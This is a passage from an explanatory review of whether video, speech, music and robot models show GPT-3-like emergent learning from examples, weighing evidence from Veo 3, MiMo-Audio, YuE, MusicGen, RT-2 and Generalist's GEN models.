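| VGGT-Ω, a specialised model | About 3 million | 6.7% |

Making the model about ten times larger cut the error by roughly a quarter. Adding 580 videos from three other collections cut the smaller model's error by about as much. Those videos show places as well as people, and some are computer-generated driving scenes modelled on one of the three benchmarks. The variety of the examples therefore probably mattered more than their number. Two model sizes are too few to tell whether the error falls smoothly or suddenly with scale.

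Pretraining clearly helped, since the model hardly learned at all when it started from random weights instead of Wan's. Wan also beat two other kinds of pretrained video network after the same fine-tuning. But those networks were smaller and had been pretrained on different data, so the comparison doesn't prove that learning to generate video is the best preparation.

GenCeption generalised to new objects within a task it had been taught. Its training videos of people each showed a single person, but the model could also handle groups, animals and robots, and it picked out details as fine as a cat's whiskers. Wang and colleagues also mention that another group had earlier adapted video models to various tasks with a few examples each. That group fine-tuned a small set of added weights, so its method wasn't in-context learning.

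### Newer generators

It is unclear whether newer models have closed the gaps found in the 2025 tests. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) notes that developers optimise many video models for creative work rather than reasoning, and the developers' own evaluations reflect this. ByteDance's paper on its model, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), reports large gains over version 1.5 in writing legible text and depicting physical events, but these ratings measure how well the model makes the video a user asked for, not how well it performs tasks it was not trained for.

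The few later reasoning scores are mixed. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* scores Seedance 2.0 at 3.52 overall on the VWG-Bench benchmark, slightly below the older Veo 3.1 at 3.55. The same paper reports 2.58 on MME-CoF for Wan 2.2 with its trained rewriter, well above Sora 2's 1.72 in 2025. The higher MME-CoF score may reflect real progress, but the rewriter contributed to it, and the two scores are comparable only if both teams generated and judged the videos in the same way.

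### A broad gain with an unknown cause

Veo 3's abilities are arguably broad. It can restore photographs, line up animals and solve mazes, which are more varied tasks than the image editors', which mostly involved marking or recolouring a picture. Like GPT-3, it did worse than specialised models on many of its tasks, and Wiedemer and colleagues compare it to a language model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions. But GPT-3 was more dependable on its best tasks. It got every two-digit addition right, whereas Veo 3 needed ten attempts to solve most small mazes.

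It is harder to judge whether Veo 3 was never taught these tasks. The team says that removing noise is the only one of its perception tasks that video models are explicitly trained on, but it did not report searching Veo 3's training data, as Brown's team did with GPT-3's. The web has plenty of videos of people solving mazes and restoring old photographs. Veo 3 also separated objects better against a green background than a white one (0.74 versus 0.66), which the researchers think may come from film-makers' green screens. Learning from such material would make success at the more familiar tasks less surprising, but it would not rule out a GPT-3-style jump, since GPT-3 learned to translate in much the same way.

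Two models are too few to show whether the apparently sudden improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3 departs from an earlier trend. The maze score probably also exaggerates the improvement, because a single illegal move makes the whole attempt a failure.

The evidence for scale as the cause is weaker still. Luo and colleagues note that Google and other makers of commercial video models do not disclose the models' designs or training data, so the difference between Veo 2 and Veo 3 could come from size, data, method or the prompt rewriter. Wiedemer and colleagues offer the comparison as evidence of rapid progress over time, and it does support that. In 2025 they wrote that video models "are on a path" to becoming general models for vision, but they softened this slightly to "may be on a path" in the 2026 version for the machine-learning conference ICML.

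## Speech: MiMo-Audio and learning from examples in sound

The Veo 3 tests used written instructions, so they don't show whether a model can learn a task from examples that are not text. Xiaomi tested this with speech. Its report *MiMo-Audio*, which the company dates to September 2025, is subtitled "Audio Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", after the title of the GPT-3 paper. Xiaomi trained the 7-billion-parameter model on more than 100 million hours of speech.

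### Turning sound into tokens

A digital recording is a list of measurements, in this case 24,000 per second. Predicting them one by one would take 1.4 million steps for a minute of speech, so a separate program called a tokenizer first compresses the sound.

Xiaomi's tokenizer describes each twenty-fifth of a second of audio with a set of numbers. It finds the closest match in a numbered catalogue of typical patterns and records that pattern's number. It then matches the remaining difference against a second catalogue, what is left after that against a third, and so on through eight catalogues. The eight recorded numbers are the tokens. Two of the catalogues have 1,024 entries and six have 128, so each set of eight tokens takes 2 × 10 + 6 × 7 = 62 bits, and a second of speech takes 25 × 62 = 1,550 bits.

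Other tokenizers use far fewer bits because they keep little more than the words. They produce what researchers call semantic tokens, often using a network trained to transcribe speech. Acoustic tokens also record how the speech sounds. Xiaomi's team measured what gets lost by converting English recordings into tokens and back, then comparing the results with the originals. Higher is better in both score columns of the table.

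| Tokenizer | Bits per second | Similarity of the voice | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-Audio | 1,550 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| BigCodec | 1,040 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Mimi | 1,100 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 175 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

GLM-4-Voice's semantic tokenizer loses almost everything about who is speaking. A language model that receives only such tokens can answer a spoken question but can't imitate the questioner's voice. Xiaomi calls its own approach "lossless", which is an exaggeration because its voice similarity is 0.85. Its tokenizer also uses about 40% more bits than Mimi, which probably explains part of its lead.

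Earlier systems had already used acoustic tokens. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2026) credits AudioLM with pioneering their combination with semantic tokens. AudioLM generated the semantic tokens first and the acoustic tokens in later steps. VALL-E (2023) used acoustic tokens to read text aloud.

Adding acoustic tokens to keep the speaker's voice can make a model worse at language. Manakul's team trained models of 1.7 billion parameters with the same amount of computation but different tokens. Accuracy at telling real spoken words from invented ones fell from 72% with semantic tokens alone to 59% with acoustic tokens added. On a test of spoken grammar, it fell from 59% to 51%, about the level of guessing. Some of this loss may be due to the fixed amount of computation, because with eight tokens for each moment of sound instead of one, the same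 number of training tokens covers an eighth as much speech.

### A text model that learned to speak

Xiaomi took its text model, MiMo-7B, and trained it further in two stages. In the first, the model learned to understand speech, and only its predictions of text counted towards the loss. The training data included transcription, descriptions of sounds, and passages that switch between speech and text. In the second stage, the model also learned to produce speech by continuing recordings and reading text aloud, sometimes in a requested style.

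Text made up half of the 7.6 trillion tokens in the two stages, counting each chunk of sound as one token. When the model generated speech in the second stage, it usually produced the words as text too, alternating five text tokens with five chunks of sound. Some of its spoken answers may therefore depend on the text it generates with them.

### Sixteen pairs of recordings

For voice conversion, the prompt contains 16 pairs of recordings. In each pair, speakers A and B say the same sentence. The prompt ends with a new sentence from A, and the model has to repeat it in B's voice. The prompt has no written instructions. All 33 recordings must fit into the model's context window, which holds about 22 minutes of sound.

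Xiaomi's team used the same format for four other tasks: changing the speaker's emotion, changing the speed, removing noise, and translating spoken English into spoken Chinese. The paper gives scores only for voice conversion and translation. For the other three, the team provides sample recordings on a web page because the results are hard to score automatically.

These tasks are varied, but MiMo-Audio meets the test of breadth only within speech, and there is less evidence for it than there was for GPT-3. Chosen samples don't show how often the model fails. The team also acknowledges that the model does poorly at generating speech with background music and at handling complex sound events.

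### Exam questions read aloud

To test general knowledge, Xiaomi's team created SpeechMMLU by having a commercial speech program read out 8,549 questions from the exam collection MMLU. Each question exists in text and in speech, and the model can answer in either. The team put five solved examples in the prompt and compared MiMo-Audio with three other open models of about the same size. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

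| Question and answer | MiMo-Audio | Step-Audio2-mini | Kimi-Audio | Baichuan-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text | 72.5 | 74.1 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| Speech to text | 69.5 | 67.8 | 67.9 | 29.9 |
| Text to speech | 71.5 | 63.4 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Speech to speech | 69.1 | 51.8 | 11.8 | 31.9 |

All four models score about the same on knowledge questions when the input and output are text. When both are speech, MiMo-Audio's score drops by only 3.4 points, while Step-Audio2-mini's drops by 22.3 and the other two drop by far more.

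Ignorance can't explain the lowest scores, because each question has four options and guessing would score about 25%. Kimi-Audio got 0% when it had to speak its answers to written questions, so it evidently failed to give any usable spoken answers. Much of MiMo-Audio's lead therefore comes from being able to answer aloud in the format the examples show. This skill is important for a speech model, but it is different from knowing more or reasoning better.

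The gap between text and speech also isn't small on every test. After further training to follow instructions, MiMo-Audio scored 72.9% answering in text but 60.2% answering in speech on Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning problems. An audio version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 70.2% in text and 67.2% in speech.

### What rose at 0.7 trillion tokens

Xiaomi bases its claim of a "GPT-3 moment" mainly on four scores tracked during training. Two are for SpeechMMLU with spoken answers, one with written questions and one with spoken questions. The other two are for voice conversion and speech translation. The team reports that all four scores rise sharply after about 0.7 trillion tokens and then level off.

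The scoring method alone probably didn't create this pattern. The two SpeechMMLU curves use an all-or-nothing measure, since each answer is either right or wrong. But the chart in *MiMo-Audio* uses similarity scores for voice conversion and COMET, a graded measure of translation quality, for translation, and both could have risen gradually.

A simpler explanation is that the model was still learning to produce intelligible speech. All four tasks require speech as output, and Xiaomi did not train the part of the network that generates sound until the second stage. The token count therefore probably starts there, although the paper does not specify this. Until the model could speak intelligibly, it would have failed all four tasks, even with graded scoring. COMET, for example, compares written translations, so a person or program must first transcribe the speech, which is impossible if it is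 unintelligible.

The exam scores support this reading. The original text model could already answer such questions, so the rise in scores for spoken answers to written questions can't come mainly from new knowledge. Some of the Qwen copies in Zhao's experiment had similarly scored near zero because they lacked the answer format.

*MiMo-Audio* has a related but more ambitious interpretation, that the simultaneous rise reflects a shared speech competence, which then generalises to new tasks. Xiaomi could separate the two explanations by plotting how accurately the model reads a plain sentence aloud over the same period. If that accuracy also improved abruptly at 0.7 trillion tokens, learning to speak would explain most of the jump. If the model could already read aloud long before then, there would be a much stronger case that it suddenly got better at learning from examples.

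MiMo-Audio therefore passes the test of suddenness for one training run, but it is unclear which ability appeared suddenly.

### Familiar tasks and new rules

Xiaomi says voice conversion and speech editing were absent from the training data. The company did deliberately teach the model to transcribe speech and read text aloud, which makes speech translation less surprising. The model may already have known how to transcribe the English, translate it as a text model would, and read out the Chinese, although nobody taught it to do all three in sequence.

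Voice conversion is better evidence for an untaught ability, because none of the listed training tasks pairs two voices saying the same sentence. The recordings may still contain such pairs. In a language lesson, for example, a pupil often repeats the teacher's sentence. Such pairs would be very hard to rule out in 100 million hours of audio.

Examples in a prompt may only help a model identify a task it already knows. SpiritLM, an older speech model built on Meta's Llama 2, seems to use them partly in this way. In *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) gave it written sentences with spoken versions, followed by a new sentence to read aloud. One example clearly improved its reading, a second helped a little more, and further examples added almost nothing. SpiritLM had trained on mixed speech and text, so the examples probably showed it which familiar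 task to do.

SpiritLM also spoke more slowly after slow examples and, when given at least three examples, faster after fast ones. It did not copy their pitch range, which is unsurprising because its semantic tokens discard most of the pitch. When Pouw and colleagues switched off the network's induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came next, it could no longer learn from examples. Induction heads matter in text models too, so speech and text models may learn from examples in much the same way.

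*AudioICL-Bench* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains nine tasks that a model can't solve just by recognising them. In one, the input is two spoken digits with a drum sound between them. The drum stands for plus, minus or times, and its meaning changes from one prompt to the next, so the model has to work it out from the examples. The researchers tested five models on 300 prompts per task. The table shows results for the strongest, Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, which has 30 billion parameters.

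| Task | Accuracy with five examples | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Sums with one drum sound | 98.7% | 33.3% |
| Sums with two drum sounds | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Counting drum hits | 68.3% | 12.5% |
| Judging the length of a noise | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| Telling a faulty machine from a normal one | 55.3% | 50.0% |

Qwen3-Omni could learn a new rule from sound. Its accuracy at counting rose from 0.3% without examples to 43% with one and 68% with five, which is consistent with working out the rule rather than just recognising a task. But without a written hint to look for a hidden pattern, its accuracy with five examples fell to 5%. It also could not combine two new rules, and every model scored zero at decoding words in Morse code, even with the whole alphabet in the prompt.

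Chen and colleagues did not test MiMo-Audio, and their models answered in text, but their distinction still helps to interpret Xiaomi's results. Translation into Chinese is a familiar task that the examples only need to identify, while in voice conversion they also supply something new, the sound of speaker B. Xiaomi could test whether the model can learn a new rule by giving it examples that follow an arbitrary one, such as whispering every sentence that mentions an animal. Models can also learn rules from examples in media other than text. *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (Breslow, Han and colleagues, 2026) found this ability in six kinds of data, but did not test speech.

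### More speech or a larger model

Xiaomi attributes the jump to the amount of speech in the training data, which it says is ten times more than any earlier open model had used. MiMo-Audio is about the same size as the three models it beats on SpeechMMLU, so its lead doesn't come from having more parameters. But the models also differ in their tokens and training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data.

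Manakul's team did compare model sizes, though with a different model, SODA. They trained it from scratch with 135 million, 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, using the same 500 billion tokens each time. As the model grew, the share of words it transcribed incorrectly fell from 28.1% to 10.2%, 7.0% and 5.0%. Its score on a test of acoustic details stayed at about 70% at every size. Improvement accelerated most sharply in text, on a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage.

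Manakul and colleagues did not see strong emergent speech or audio skills from pretraining alone. This weakens the idea that such skills appear whenever a speech model gets larger, but it doesn't refute Xiaomi's result. SODA was trained on about 305,000 hours of speech, repeated roughly four times. MiMo-Audio's scores rose only after some 15 million hours, if the token count in Xiaomi's curves starts with the second stage and about half of those tokens were sound. Manakul's team also did not test learning from examples, the ability that Xiaomi reports, and left it to future work.

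Their scaling law suggests that Xiaomi was right to concentrate on data. From 64 smaller models, they estimate that the best use of ten times more computation is to make the model about 2.3 times larger and train it on about 3.8 times more tokens. For text, an earlier study had recommended increasing both equally. The difference is probably because a token of sound carries less information than a token of text.

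They also tested whether starting from a text model, as Xiaomi did, helps. At 1.7 billion parameters, SODA got 7.0% of words wrong in transcription when trained from scratch and 17.3% when it started from a text model, although the second version had more knowledge from text. MiMo-Audio's text training probably contributed a lot to its exam scores, but it may not have contributed much to its skill with voices.

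Xiaomi's evidence suggests that more training on speech produced the jump, but Xiaomi has no evidence about the effect of model size. Repeating the GPT-3 experiment in speech would mean training several sizes of MiMo-Audio on the same recordings and giving each of them the same 16 pairs of voices.

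## Music: from Jukebox to full songs on request

Music models turn sound into tokens much as speech models do, so Xiaomi's test could be adapted to music. The prompt could contain several piano pieces, each followed by the same piece arranged for string quartet, and end with a new piano piece for the model to arrange. A general music model would do this without special training. With the same weights, it could also continue a tune, add a bass line to a guitar part, separate a singer from the band, write out the notes of a recording, turn a ballad into a rap and identify where a song changes key.

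There is no published evidence that any one model can do all this from a prompt, but the music itself has clearly improved since 2019.

### From written notes to full songs

OpenAI's MuseNet (2019) predicted written notes. Jukebox, which OpenAI released a few weeks before GPT-3 in 2020, predicted compressed sound, so it could also sing. In *YuE* (2025), Yuan, Lin and colleagues write that Jukebox's output had noticeable flaws and gave users little control, and that the singing in such early systems typically lacked coherent lyrics.

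In 2023, Google's MusicLM and Meta's MusicGen let users generate music by describing what they wanted. According to *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023), MusicGen learned from 30-second extracts of 20,000 hours of licensed music, most of it instrumental. One version could also follow a tune supplied by the user, because Meta had trained it to do so.

By January 2025, companies such as Suno and Udio offered full songs with vocals but had not disclosed how their systems worked. That month, Yuan's team released YuE, an open model with 7 billion parameters that turns lyrics into songs of up to five minutes. The team also described what had failed, so its paper is useful for understanding what full songs required.

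At first, the researchers put all the lyrics before the song. The model's output began to drift from the lyrics after about 3,000 tokens of music and stopped following them after 6,000, even when the model had trained on sequences of 16,000. The researchers got much better results by splitting each song into verses, choruses and other sections, 14 on average, and putting each section's lyrics directly before its audio. They also used two tokens for each moment, one for the voice and one for the instruments, because a single token often failed to capture the words when the instruments were loud.

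Alibaba's Qwen-Music, from July 2026, adds a planning step. A language model can draft a rough vocal melody before generating tokens for the whole song, which a diffusion model turns into stereo sound (*Qwen-Music Technical Report*, 2026). In Alibaba's own blind test against Suno V5.5, professional raters preferred Qwen-Music 50.3% of the time, which is practically a tie.

It is further behind on a public leaderboard from the firm Artificial Analysis, where listeners choose between pairs of songs and their choices produce Elo ratings. Suno V5.5 has 1,170 points, Qwen-Music 1,116, Google's Lyria 3 Pro 1,082 and Udio v1.5 Allegro 968. On the usual Elo scale, Suno's 54-point lead over Qwen-Music means listeners would prefer its song about 58% of the time.

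### How to score a song

The most direct measure is a listening test, in which people rate clips or choose the better of two. In YuE's main test, 40 researchers, including seven trained musicians, judged 42 songs from each system. They rated YuE about as good as Udio and worse than Suno V4.

Automatic measures are cheaper. The Fréchet audio distance (FAD) compares a set of generated recordings with a set of real ones. A network first describes each clip with a list of numbers. If the list had only one number, the distance would be

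distance = (mean of real clips − mean of generated clips)² + (spread of real clips − spread of generated clips)²

where the spread is the standard deviation. The full version uses many numbers and also compares how they vary together. A low distance means that the two sets are similar overall, but it doesn't identify the good songs. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) includes among its guiding questions what such distances can establish and where they fail.

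Other measures check whether the music fits the text prompt. They use a network trained to match recordings with captions, which converts the music and the prompt into lists of numbers and compares them. The result depends heavily on the network. CLAP ranked YuE last of five systems, while the newer CLaMP 3 ranked it first. Listeners' judgements of how well songs followed their lyrics correlated moderately with CLaMP 3's scores (0.42) and weakly and negatively with CLAP's (−0.25).

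All these measures score only music generated from a description, so a model that also learned to transcribe recordings would get no credit for it. In the *Academic Text-to-Music Grand Challenge* (2026), for example, listeners rate ten-second clips for sound quality, musicality and overall impression. One of the five prompts in each questionnaire is of a type not found in the training data, but it is still a request for music. Researchers could measure a model's range of abilities by also giving it tasks with known answers, such as recovering the bass part from a mix.

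### Do larger models make better music?

Meta trained MusicGen at three sizes on the same data, then had listeners rate the output from 1 to 100 in two tests. One test used descriptions from MusicCaps, a public collection, and the other used descriptions of music that Meta had kept out of training. Higher ratings and lower distances are better.

| Parameters | Rating, MusicCaps | FAD, MusicCaps | Rating, Meta's music | FAD, Meta's music |
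|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 78.4 | 3.1 | 78.3 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 billion | 80.7 | 3.4 | 81.9 | 0.86 |
| 3.3 billion | 84.8 | 3.8 | 79.2 | 0.82 |

Making the model eleven times larger added about six points in one test and one point in the other. The distance measure did not track listeners' ratings. On MusicCaps it got worse as the ratings rose, perhaps because many recordings in that collection are described as "noisy", so cleaner sound resembles them less. On Meta's music it kept improving when the rating fell.

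Size had a more consistent effect on following instructions. In tests in *Mustango* (2023), the 1.5-billion-parameter MusicGen beat the smallest MusicGen on 17 of 18 scores for tempo, key, chords and beat. *Amadeus* (2025) reports that a model for written music improved on every measure of text control when its developers enlarged it to 500 million parameters.

The YuE family shows a larger effect. Listeners preferred the 7-billion-parameter version to the 2-billion one, and the 2-billion one to the 0.5-billion one. Transcription software got about 70% of the sung words wrong with the smallest version and about 20% with the largest. But the largest version also trained on at least twice as many tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

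Yuan's team trained models on music without any text, then fine-tuned them to sing given words. Models with under a billion parameters had moderate success, but the 7-billion-parameter model failed. The team suspects that the general patterns it had already learned were too strong for fine-tuning to change. They give no scores for this experiment, but the result suggests that even a large enough music model may not adapt to every task.

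Model size predicts quality poorly across systems. The 3.58-billion-parameter model in *YuE2* (2026) scores higher than six larger models on its developers' musicality index.

*Generating Piano Music with Transformers* (Lehmkuhl, Ilyés-Kun and colleagues, 2025) compared models of four sizes trained on 200 hours of classical piano. Five listeners' ratings averaged 2.84 out of 5 at 62 million parameters, 2.86 at 155 million, 3.22 at 439 million and 3.17 at 950 million. That could be a small step followed by a plateau, but five listeners are too few to be sure. Pretraining the 155-million-parameter model on a larger and more varied collection raised its score from 2.85 to 3.25, about the same gain as from nearly tripling its size.

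### What happens when the music runs out

Written music is easier to study than recordings because a tune takes up far fewer tokens. Qu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *MUPT*, trained five models, from 190 million to 4.23 billion parameters, on 6.9 million pieces in ABC notation, which writes notes as letters. The whole collection has 33.6 billion tokens, about a ninth of what each GPT-3 model processed in training. A music model therefore soon has to reuse its data, and the team's scaling law allows for this:

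loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + d / (N^α × D^β) + overfitting

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes, counting repeats. E is the floor. The next two terms shrink as the model or the amount of training grows, and the fourth adjusts for how the two interact. The last term covers overfitting, when a model learns its training pieces so closely that it gets worse at predicting new ones:

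overfitting = GELU(a × D + b × log N − c × log U − k)

U is the number of different tokens in the collection, and the team estimates a, b, c and k from its training runs. GELU is a function that stays near zero for inputs well below zero and roughly equals its input for large positive ones. The penalty is therefore negligible at first and grows once the model has repeated the data too often. It starts to grow sooner for a larger model or a smaller collection.

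In *MuPT* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, the team also discounted repeated music by replacing D with

effective D = U × (1 − r^(D/U)) / (1 − r)

where r is between 0 and 1. If r were 0.5, the second pass through the collection would count half as much as the first, and the third a quarter as much. Three passes would then be worth 1.75 passes of new music, and endless repetition would never be worth more than two. The final version drops this discount from its main formula but keeps the overfitting term.

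Qu's team fitted the final law to the three smaller models, then used it to predict the loss of the two larger ones. It explained 96% of the variation, while DeepMind's Chinchilla law, derived from language models, did slightly worse than always guessing the average. For the same amount of computation, the best choice under DeepMind's law is a model with 990 million parameters trained for about six passes through the music, while under the music law it is a model with about 2.1 billion parameters trained for fewer than three. When the team kept training a model with 1.07 billion parameters, it did begin to overfit after about three passes.

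The law covers only loss, which can be a poor guide to how the music sounds. Lehmkuhl's team trained its piano models on the same recordings 225 times. Loss on new pieces rose, but the music often became more coherent. The team did not think the models were copying, because the output was too flawed to pass for the original pieces.

### Few tests of untaught tasks

Hardly anyone has tested whether a music model can learn a new task from examples. Breslow and colleagues found "little evidence in either direction" before running their own test. They trained a model with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of solo piano, then used notes to encode strings of eight ones and zeros. Each example paired a string with another made from it by a hidden rule, such as reversing the order.

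After 32 examples, the model completed 17.3% of new strings correctly. When the researchers shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer followed the rule, it got 16.3% right, so it had learned almost nothing about the rule from the examples. The same comparison gave a difference of 25 percentage points for the largest Image GPT and 14 for a Qwen language model. But those models were far larger than the piano model, and completing binary strings is an unusual task for a piano model. Breslow and colleagues treat such failures as only weak evidence that an ability is absent.

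Yuan's team uses the term "in-context learning" for a different ability. The prompt contains 20 to 40 seconds of an existing song, and YuE generates a new song in that voice or style. The team trained the model to do this on 40 billion tokens of songs preceded by such extracts. The extract guides how the result sounds, but the task is always to write a song.

The YuE paper also lists "emergent abilities", including vibrato, Beijing opera, and scat singing when the lyrics run out. It illustrates them with selected recordings but gives no success rates for large and small models. YuE probably learned these skills from recordings of people singing in these ways. They are impressive, but they are still part of making songs.

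YuE has learned more about music than a user can get from it by prompting. A classifier trained on its internal activity identified the key of a piece with 67.0% accuracy, slightly better than the 65.6% of the best specialised network in the comparison. As with Image GPT, though, the classifier needed labelled examples.

General language models provide better evidence of untaught musical abilities. Qu's team gave GPT-4 the first bar of a piece in ABC notation and asked it to continue the piece. Only 51% of its attempts were valid notation. Listeners preferred the specialised MuPT model to GPT-4 in 115 of 150 comparisons, but they preferred GPT-4 to random notes in 106 of 150. GPT-4 had probably seen ABC tunes on the web, just as GPT-3 had seen translations.

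Language models can also use musical examples in a prompt. In *Inferring Value Criteria from Ordinal Preferences* (2026), a model saw how a hidden scoring rule, such as a preference for descending melodies, ranked some pieces, and then wrote new ones to suit the rule. The examples mainly raised the average score of its pieces. For two of the five rules, the model wrote its best piece without seeing any examples.

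These abilities are uneven. In *Teaching LLMs Music Theory with In-Context Learning and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), ChatGPT answered every question on terminology and history correctly without teaching material in the prompt, but scored zero on transposition in three of four notations. *The MUSE Benchmark* (2025) tested Google's Gemini models on four listening tasks, including recognising the shape of a melody and detecting a change of key. People with more musical training did better on all four, but giving the Gemini models more examples did not consistently improve their scores.

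### Better songs, but the same task

Music arguably had its jump in quality when systems began generating full songs with vocals. Most academic systems before YuE could produce only about 30 seconds of music, and they handled singing and instruments separately. A song several minutes long with understandable words might appeal to many people who had no use for a short instrumental clip.

That is closer to what OpenAI meant by a "GPT-3.5 moment" for Sora 2 than to what happened with GPT-3. Music generators fail the test of breadth on current evidence. For example, developing YuE required other programs to separate voices from instruments, divide songs into sections, label their style, track their pitch and transcribe their words. A general music model could have done much of this work itself. There are also specialised models for adding accompaniment, such as the one in *StemGen* (2023).

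Music generators also don't meet the requirement that new abilities appear without specific training. Alibaba trained Qwen-Music for both of its main tasks, writing songs from text and making cover versions.

It is unclear whether the gain in quality was sudden, because nobody has published a series of comparable models from before and after full songs appeared. Steady progress in singing could look sudden, since a song with most of its words wrong is useless to most people. More recent progress is uneven but not dramatic. On the leaderboard, Suno V5 is 8 points above V4.5, and V5.5 is 75 points above V5. *LAION-Audio-XL* (2026), a study of models that match sound with text, found that music scores improved from the start as computation increased, while speech scores hardly moved until training passed a certain amount.

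Scale alone can't explain the gain either. Just training on longer sequences had failed, and YuE needed a new arrangement of lyrics and separate tokens for the voice. Suno and Udio have not disclosed their methods or training data, so outsiders can't tell how much scale improved their systems.

Music models may lack breadth partly because recordings, unlike web pages, rarely contain tasks with their answers, such as a song followed by its separate parts. Narrow interfaces also make untaught abilities hard to find, since users can't give a set of examples to a service that accepts only lyrics and a style. YuE avoids this interface limit because its weights are public. Its context window holds about five and a half minutes of music, enough for the 33 recordings in Xiaomi's voice test if each lasted just under ten seconds.

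The shortage of music may matter more. YuE trained on 650,000 hours of music, only about a tenth of which had usable lyrics. MiMo-Audio's ability to learn from examples appeared only after training on 15 million hours of speech, by a rough estimate. If music models need anywhere near that much data, no open model has trained on close to enough, and licensed collections such as MusicGen's 20,000 hours are smaller still.

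## Robots: from RT-2 to GEN-1.5

Robot developers have even less data than music developers because, as CzechCrunch's *Vědci opustili skvělé kariéry a plní si miliardový sen* points out, there is no equivalent of the internet for robot movements. In 2023, Google got around this by starting from a model already trained on web text and pictures. The American start-up Generalist has instead recorded hundreds of thousands of hours of people working with their hands. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra turned out to be able to move a robot arm directly, although OpenAI had taken neither approach.

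### RT-2: web knowledge in a robot arm

Google built RT-2 from PaLM-E, a model that could look at a picture and write commands for a robot in English. A smaller program then turned each command into movements. For RT-2, Google removed that program and trained the large model to write the movements itself, as numbers. Understanding AI gives "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217" as an example. After the leading 1, three numbers give a position for the gripper, three give its rotation, and the last sets how far it opens. The arm moves a few inches, the model receives a new picture, and the cycle repeats, often dozens of times per task. The training examples came from people steering 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 tasks in test kitchens.

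Google tested RT-2 in more than 6,000 trials. According to Google's *Speaking robot*, RT-2 did no better than its predecessor RT-1 on tasks from the robot training data, but succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with RT-1's 32%. Google DeepMind also tested three kinds of task that combine web knowledge with the robot's experience: understanding symbols, reasoning and recognising people. On these, RT-2 did more than three times as well as earlier systems, according to a copy of the announcement, AI Singapore's *RT-2* (2024).

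In the best-known trial, the robot had to move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, who did not appear in any of its robot data. The model had learned her face from the web and had practised moving objects in the test kitchens, so only the combination was new. RT-2 is therefore good evidence that a robot can act on concepts it learned elsewhere, but much weaker evidence that it can learn new movements. Google also reports that RT-2 had partly learned how to throw away rubbish without training for that action, though this too may consist of familiar steps such as picking things up and letting go.

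The movements were clumsy. A robot ideally needs about 50 instructions a second, and the smallest RT-2, with 5 billion parameters, produced about five. In an interview, Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2, recalled "huge, huge excitement" about the Taylor Swift trial but called it "totally unimpressive" as a display of what robots could do.

Understanding Robots reports that RT-2 came in several sizes up to 55 billion parameters and that the largest was the most capable. This is better evidence for the effect of size than the comparison with RT-1. But the largest version needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. Developers then made their robot models smaller so they would run faster, whereas GPT-3's success had led language model developers to build larger ones. The largest specialised robot models in wide use today have about 15 billion parameters.

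Hausman left Google with four colleagues from the RT-2 team to found Physical Intelligence. The company wanted a general model that it could specialise for new tasks with modest amounts of data. Its first model, π0 (October 2024), has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to produce a second of movement. The company says that π0.5, from April 2025, could clean up a kitchen or bedroom it had never been in. In December 2025 it reported that the ability to learn from videos of people emerges as its models scale. It says it added a memory for tasks longer than ten minutes in March 2026, and it describes π0.7, from April 2026, as a "step-change in generalization". Customers can still upload data and fine-tune the models for their own robots.

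### Recording people instead of robots

Generalist trained its November 2025 model, GEN-0, on 270,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company says the pretraining data for GEN-0 and its successor, GEN-1, contained no robot data, only recordings from cheap devices that people wore while they worked.

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* claims there is a size threshold. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in training, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The company calls this a "phase transition" and suggests that physical intelligence may need a larger minimum model than language does.

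The evidence doesn't show that the larger models gained an ability the small one lacked. Generalist reports no model between 1 and 6 billion parameters, so the change could be gradual. It also measured prediction error, the difference between the movement the model predicted and the one the person made, on a task it had kept out of training. The small model did stop learning, which is useful to know when deciding how large a model to build.

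GEN-0 also followed a scaling law for the amount of data:

error = (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of recorded movement sequences in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants that the company estimates separately for each set of tasks. Generalist took models pretrained on different amounts of data and fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks. The error fell on all 16 as the pretraining data grew. Unlike the formulas for language and images, this one has the error approach zero as data grows. It can't hold forever, because two people rarely fold a shirt in exactly the same way, so some error will remain. In the company's blind tests on real robots, models with more pretraining also succeeded more often.

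GEN-1 followed in April 2026, trained on more than half a million hours of data. Generalist reports the following success rates for GEN-1 with about one hour of robot data per task.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

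The step from 19% to 64% is more informative, because the untrained version used GEN-0's design and the main difference was pretraining. GEN-1 used more data and computation, but it also added new training methods, learning from trial and error, and a new way of running the model, so the rise from 64% to 99% can't be attributed to scale alone. Generalist says GEN-1 did not reach such high rates on every task the company tried.

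### One demonstration in the prompt

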